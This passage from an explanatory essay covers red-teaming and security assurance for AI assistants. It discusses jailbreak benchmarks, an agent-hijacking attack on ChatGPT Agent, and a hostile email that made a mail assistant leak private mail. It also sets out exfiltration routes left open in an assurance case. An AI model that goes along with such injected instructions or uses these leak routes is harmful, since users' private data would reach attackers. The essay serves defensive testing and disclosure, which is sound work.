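Benchmarks can still establish some claims. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) ran an automated test with 25 jailbreak cases on nine recent models and found all of them vulnerable to some degree. Each real success disproves the claim that the model resists this attack, whatever the benchmark leaves out. The automated judge was right 92% of the time, so about two of every 25 verdicts may be wrong, and a person should check the results for any model that appears to have failed only once or twice.

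A clean result can also support a claim about a stated set of attacks, within the limits set out in Kaur's ladder of claims. The institute's argument therefore counts decisively against using a score to support the seventh claim, "the assistant is secure", but not against using one to support the second.

### What should follow a finding

Finding a fault improves security only if somebody acts on it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that organisations record each issue, rank it by risk, repair it, and check that the repair has not caused new problems. It describes testing without these steps as "performative".

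Some flaws can be fixed quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. Its testers combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, and their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Such an attack depends on several steps, so fixing an ordinary software flaw can stop it even if the model can still be fooled.

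Faults in the model itself are harder to fix. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems, including adversarial examples, have no known fix.

They recommend distinguishing classes of weakness from particular flaws, as software security already does with two public catalogues, CWE for the classes and CVE for flaws in particular products. Prompt injection would be a class, and a specific attack on a mail assistant would be an instance of it. The developer may be able to fix the instance, but should keep listing the class as an open problem. The remaining defences are to block known attacks, make new ones harder, and design the rest of the system so that it does not rely on the model. Network engineers treat the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the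 internet's networks, similarly because it is insecure by design but too widely used to replace.

Apostol Vassilev of NIST takes a similar view in Goldman's article. Vassilev says no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, so firms should keep testing and updating their defences and prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks. The aim is to make new attacks difficult and costly to find.

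The owner should also tell the model's supplier, since other products may use the same model. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the affected firms time to respond, and then publishes it. Sinha and colleagues expect flaws that have no fix to need more time and coordination, especially in models with public weights. They also want firms to protect good-faith testers from legal action and let them publish after a grace period. A severity rating helps the firms decide which flaws to deal with first.

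### The first claim

The first claim, that last month's reported attack no longer works, needs a regression test, which checks every new version for an old failure. The owner has the email, so this is the easiest of the seven claims to support. The testers should still start with the old version, to confirm that they can reproduce the attack and measure how often it succeeds.

The email's success rate before the repair determines how many times testers need to repeat the attack afterwards. If the email worked 40% of the time before the repair, 100 failed attempts in a row would be overwhelming evidence that something had changed. If it worked only 2% of the time, an unrepaired assistant would still have a 13% chance of resisting 100 attempts in a row (0.98¹⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 149 attempts.

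To check that the repair covers more than the exact email, the testers should also try versions the developers did not use when making the repair, such as ones with new wording, another language or a different hiding place. They should also send ordinary emails to check whether the repaired assistant has started to reject genuine requests.

The owner could then say, "The email reported on 3 November obtained private mail in 40 of 100 attempts against version 11 and in none of 300 against version 12, with the same settings." With 95% confidence, that email's success rate against version 12 is below about 1%. The results for the altered versions of the email belong in a separate sentence, because this claim covers only the original.

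### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It requires them to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. This explicit duty is narrower than the claim by Lempinen and colleagues that the Act makes red-teaming a necessity for AI systems.

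For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act calls for tests against metrics and thresholds the provider defined in advance. Article 15 also requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses through attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, but it sets no maximum attack success rate. The Act phases in these duties later than those for general-purpose models.

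An ordinary mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but its owner still has a duty to test because mail contains personal data. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing how well security measures work.

Official guidance leaves much to judgment as well. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access* notes that the code does not explain what this means in practice. The ETSI report describes methods for testing only the AI component. A 2023 US executive order told federal agencies to develop red-teaming guidelines, but the government rescinded it in January 2025.

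### The parts of an assurance case

An owner who has to justify a security claim to a regulator or a customer can write an assurance case, an argument that connects the claim to the evidence for it. It has four parts:

- The *claim* states what will not happen, to which system, under which threat model and for how long.
- The *evidence* consists of test results, proofs, code reviews and records.
- The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.
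- The *defeaters* are possible facts that would undermine the case. A leak would contradict the claim, a faulty test server would discredit the evidence, and a way out of the system that nobody had listed would break the argument.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause serious harm. The main claim is that safeguards keep this risk low. Testers try to evade the safeguards and estimate how much effort this takes. A mathematical model then uses the estimate to calculate how far the safeguards would deter misuse. The developer keeps updating the calculation after release so it can respond if the risk rises.

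In a written assurance case, the argument links the test results to the claim that a product is safe enough. A finding that a jailbreak takes 50 hours of work doesn't establish that claim alone, because safety also depends on how many attackers would spend 50 hours and what they could do afterwards. Writing out the argument also makes it easier to look for defeaters. For example, the case would fail if real attackers were much more skilled than the testers, or if one of them published a working method that others could copy in minutes.

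### A short case for the mail assistant

Suppose the owner's main claim is that, from January to March 2027, no hostile email will cause version 12 of the assistant to give private mail to anyone outside the approved list. The owner argues that text can leave the system only in a message or through another network connection, and that they have controlled both. The table sets out the case, with invented test results.

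| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can send messages only to approved addresses | Code review; gateway tests that caught 19 of 20 planted faults | The gateway and the mail server interpret an address differently |
| No other program sends the assistant's text outside | Network settings; failed attempts to load pictures and open links | A connection that nobody listed |
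| Approved recipients do not pass private mail to outsiders | Agreements with suppliers; the firm's own account security | An attacker controls a supplier's mailbox |
| The system in use matches the one tested | Version records; new tests after each change | An administrator adds a tool without telling the testers |

All four supporting claims have to be true, so the doubts about them add up. If each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%. A longer case with more evidence may therefore be no stronger if it also depends on more assumptions.

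The third row is the weakest. Suppose that 60 of the 140 approved addresses belong to people outside the firm, and that each of their mailboxes has an independent 1% chance of being taken over by an attacker during the three months. The chance that at least one is taken over is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The attacker would still need to make the assistant send private mail to that address, but the gateway would let the message through. The only remaining protection would be the model's resistance to prompt injection, for which the case contains no evidence. The owner could add the results of an adaptive test, or remove the outside addresses and have a person approve each message to a supplier.

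The argument also has a gap that the table does not show. Text can leave through a person as well as a network connection, for example if a false summary persuades an employee to send a private file to a stranger. More tests of the gateway would not reveal this route, so someone who did not write the case should look for missing routes before the owner signs it.
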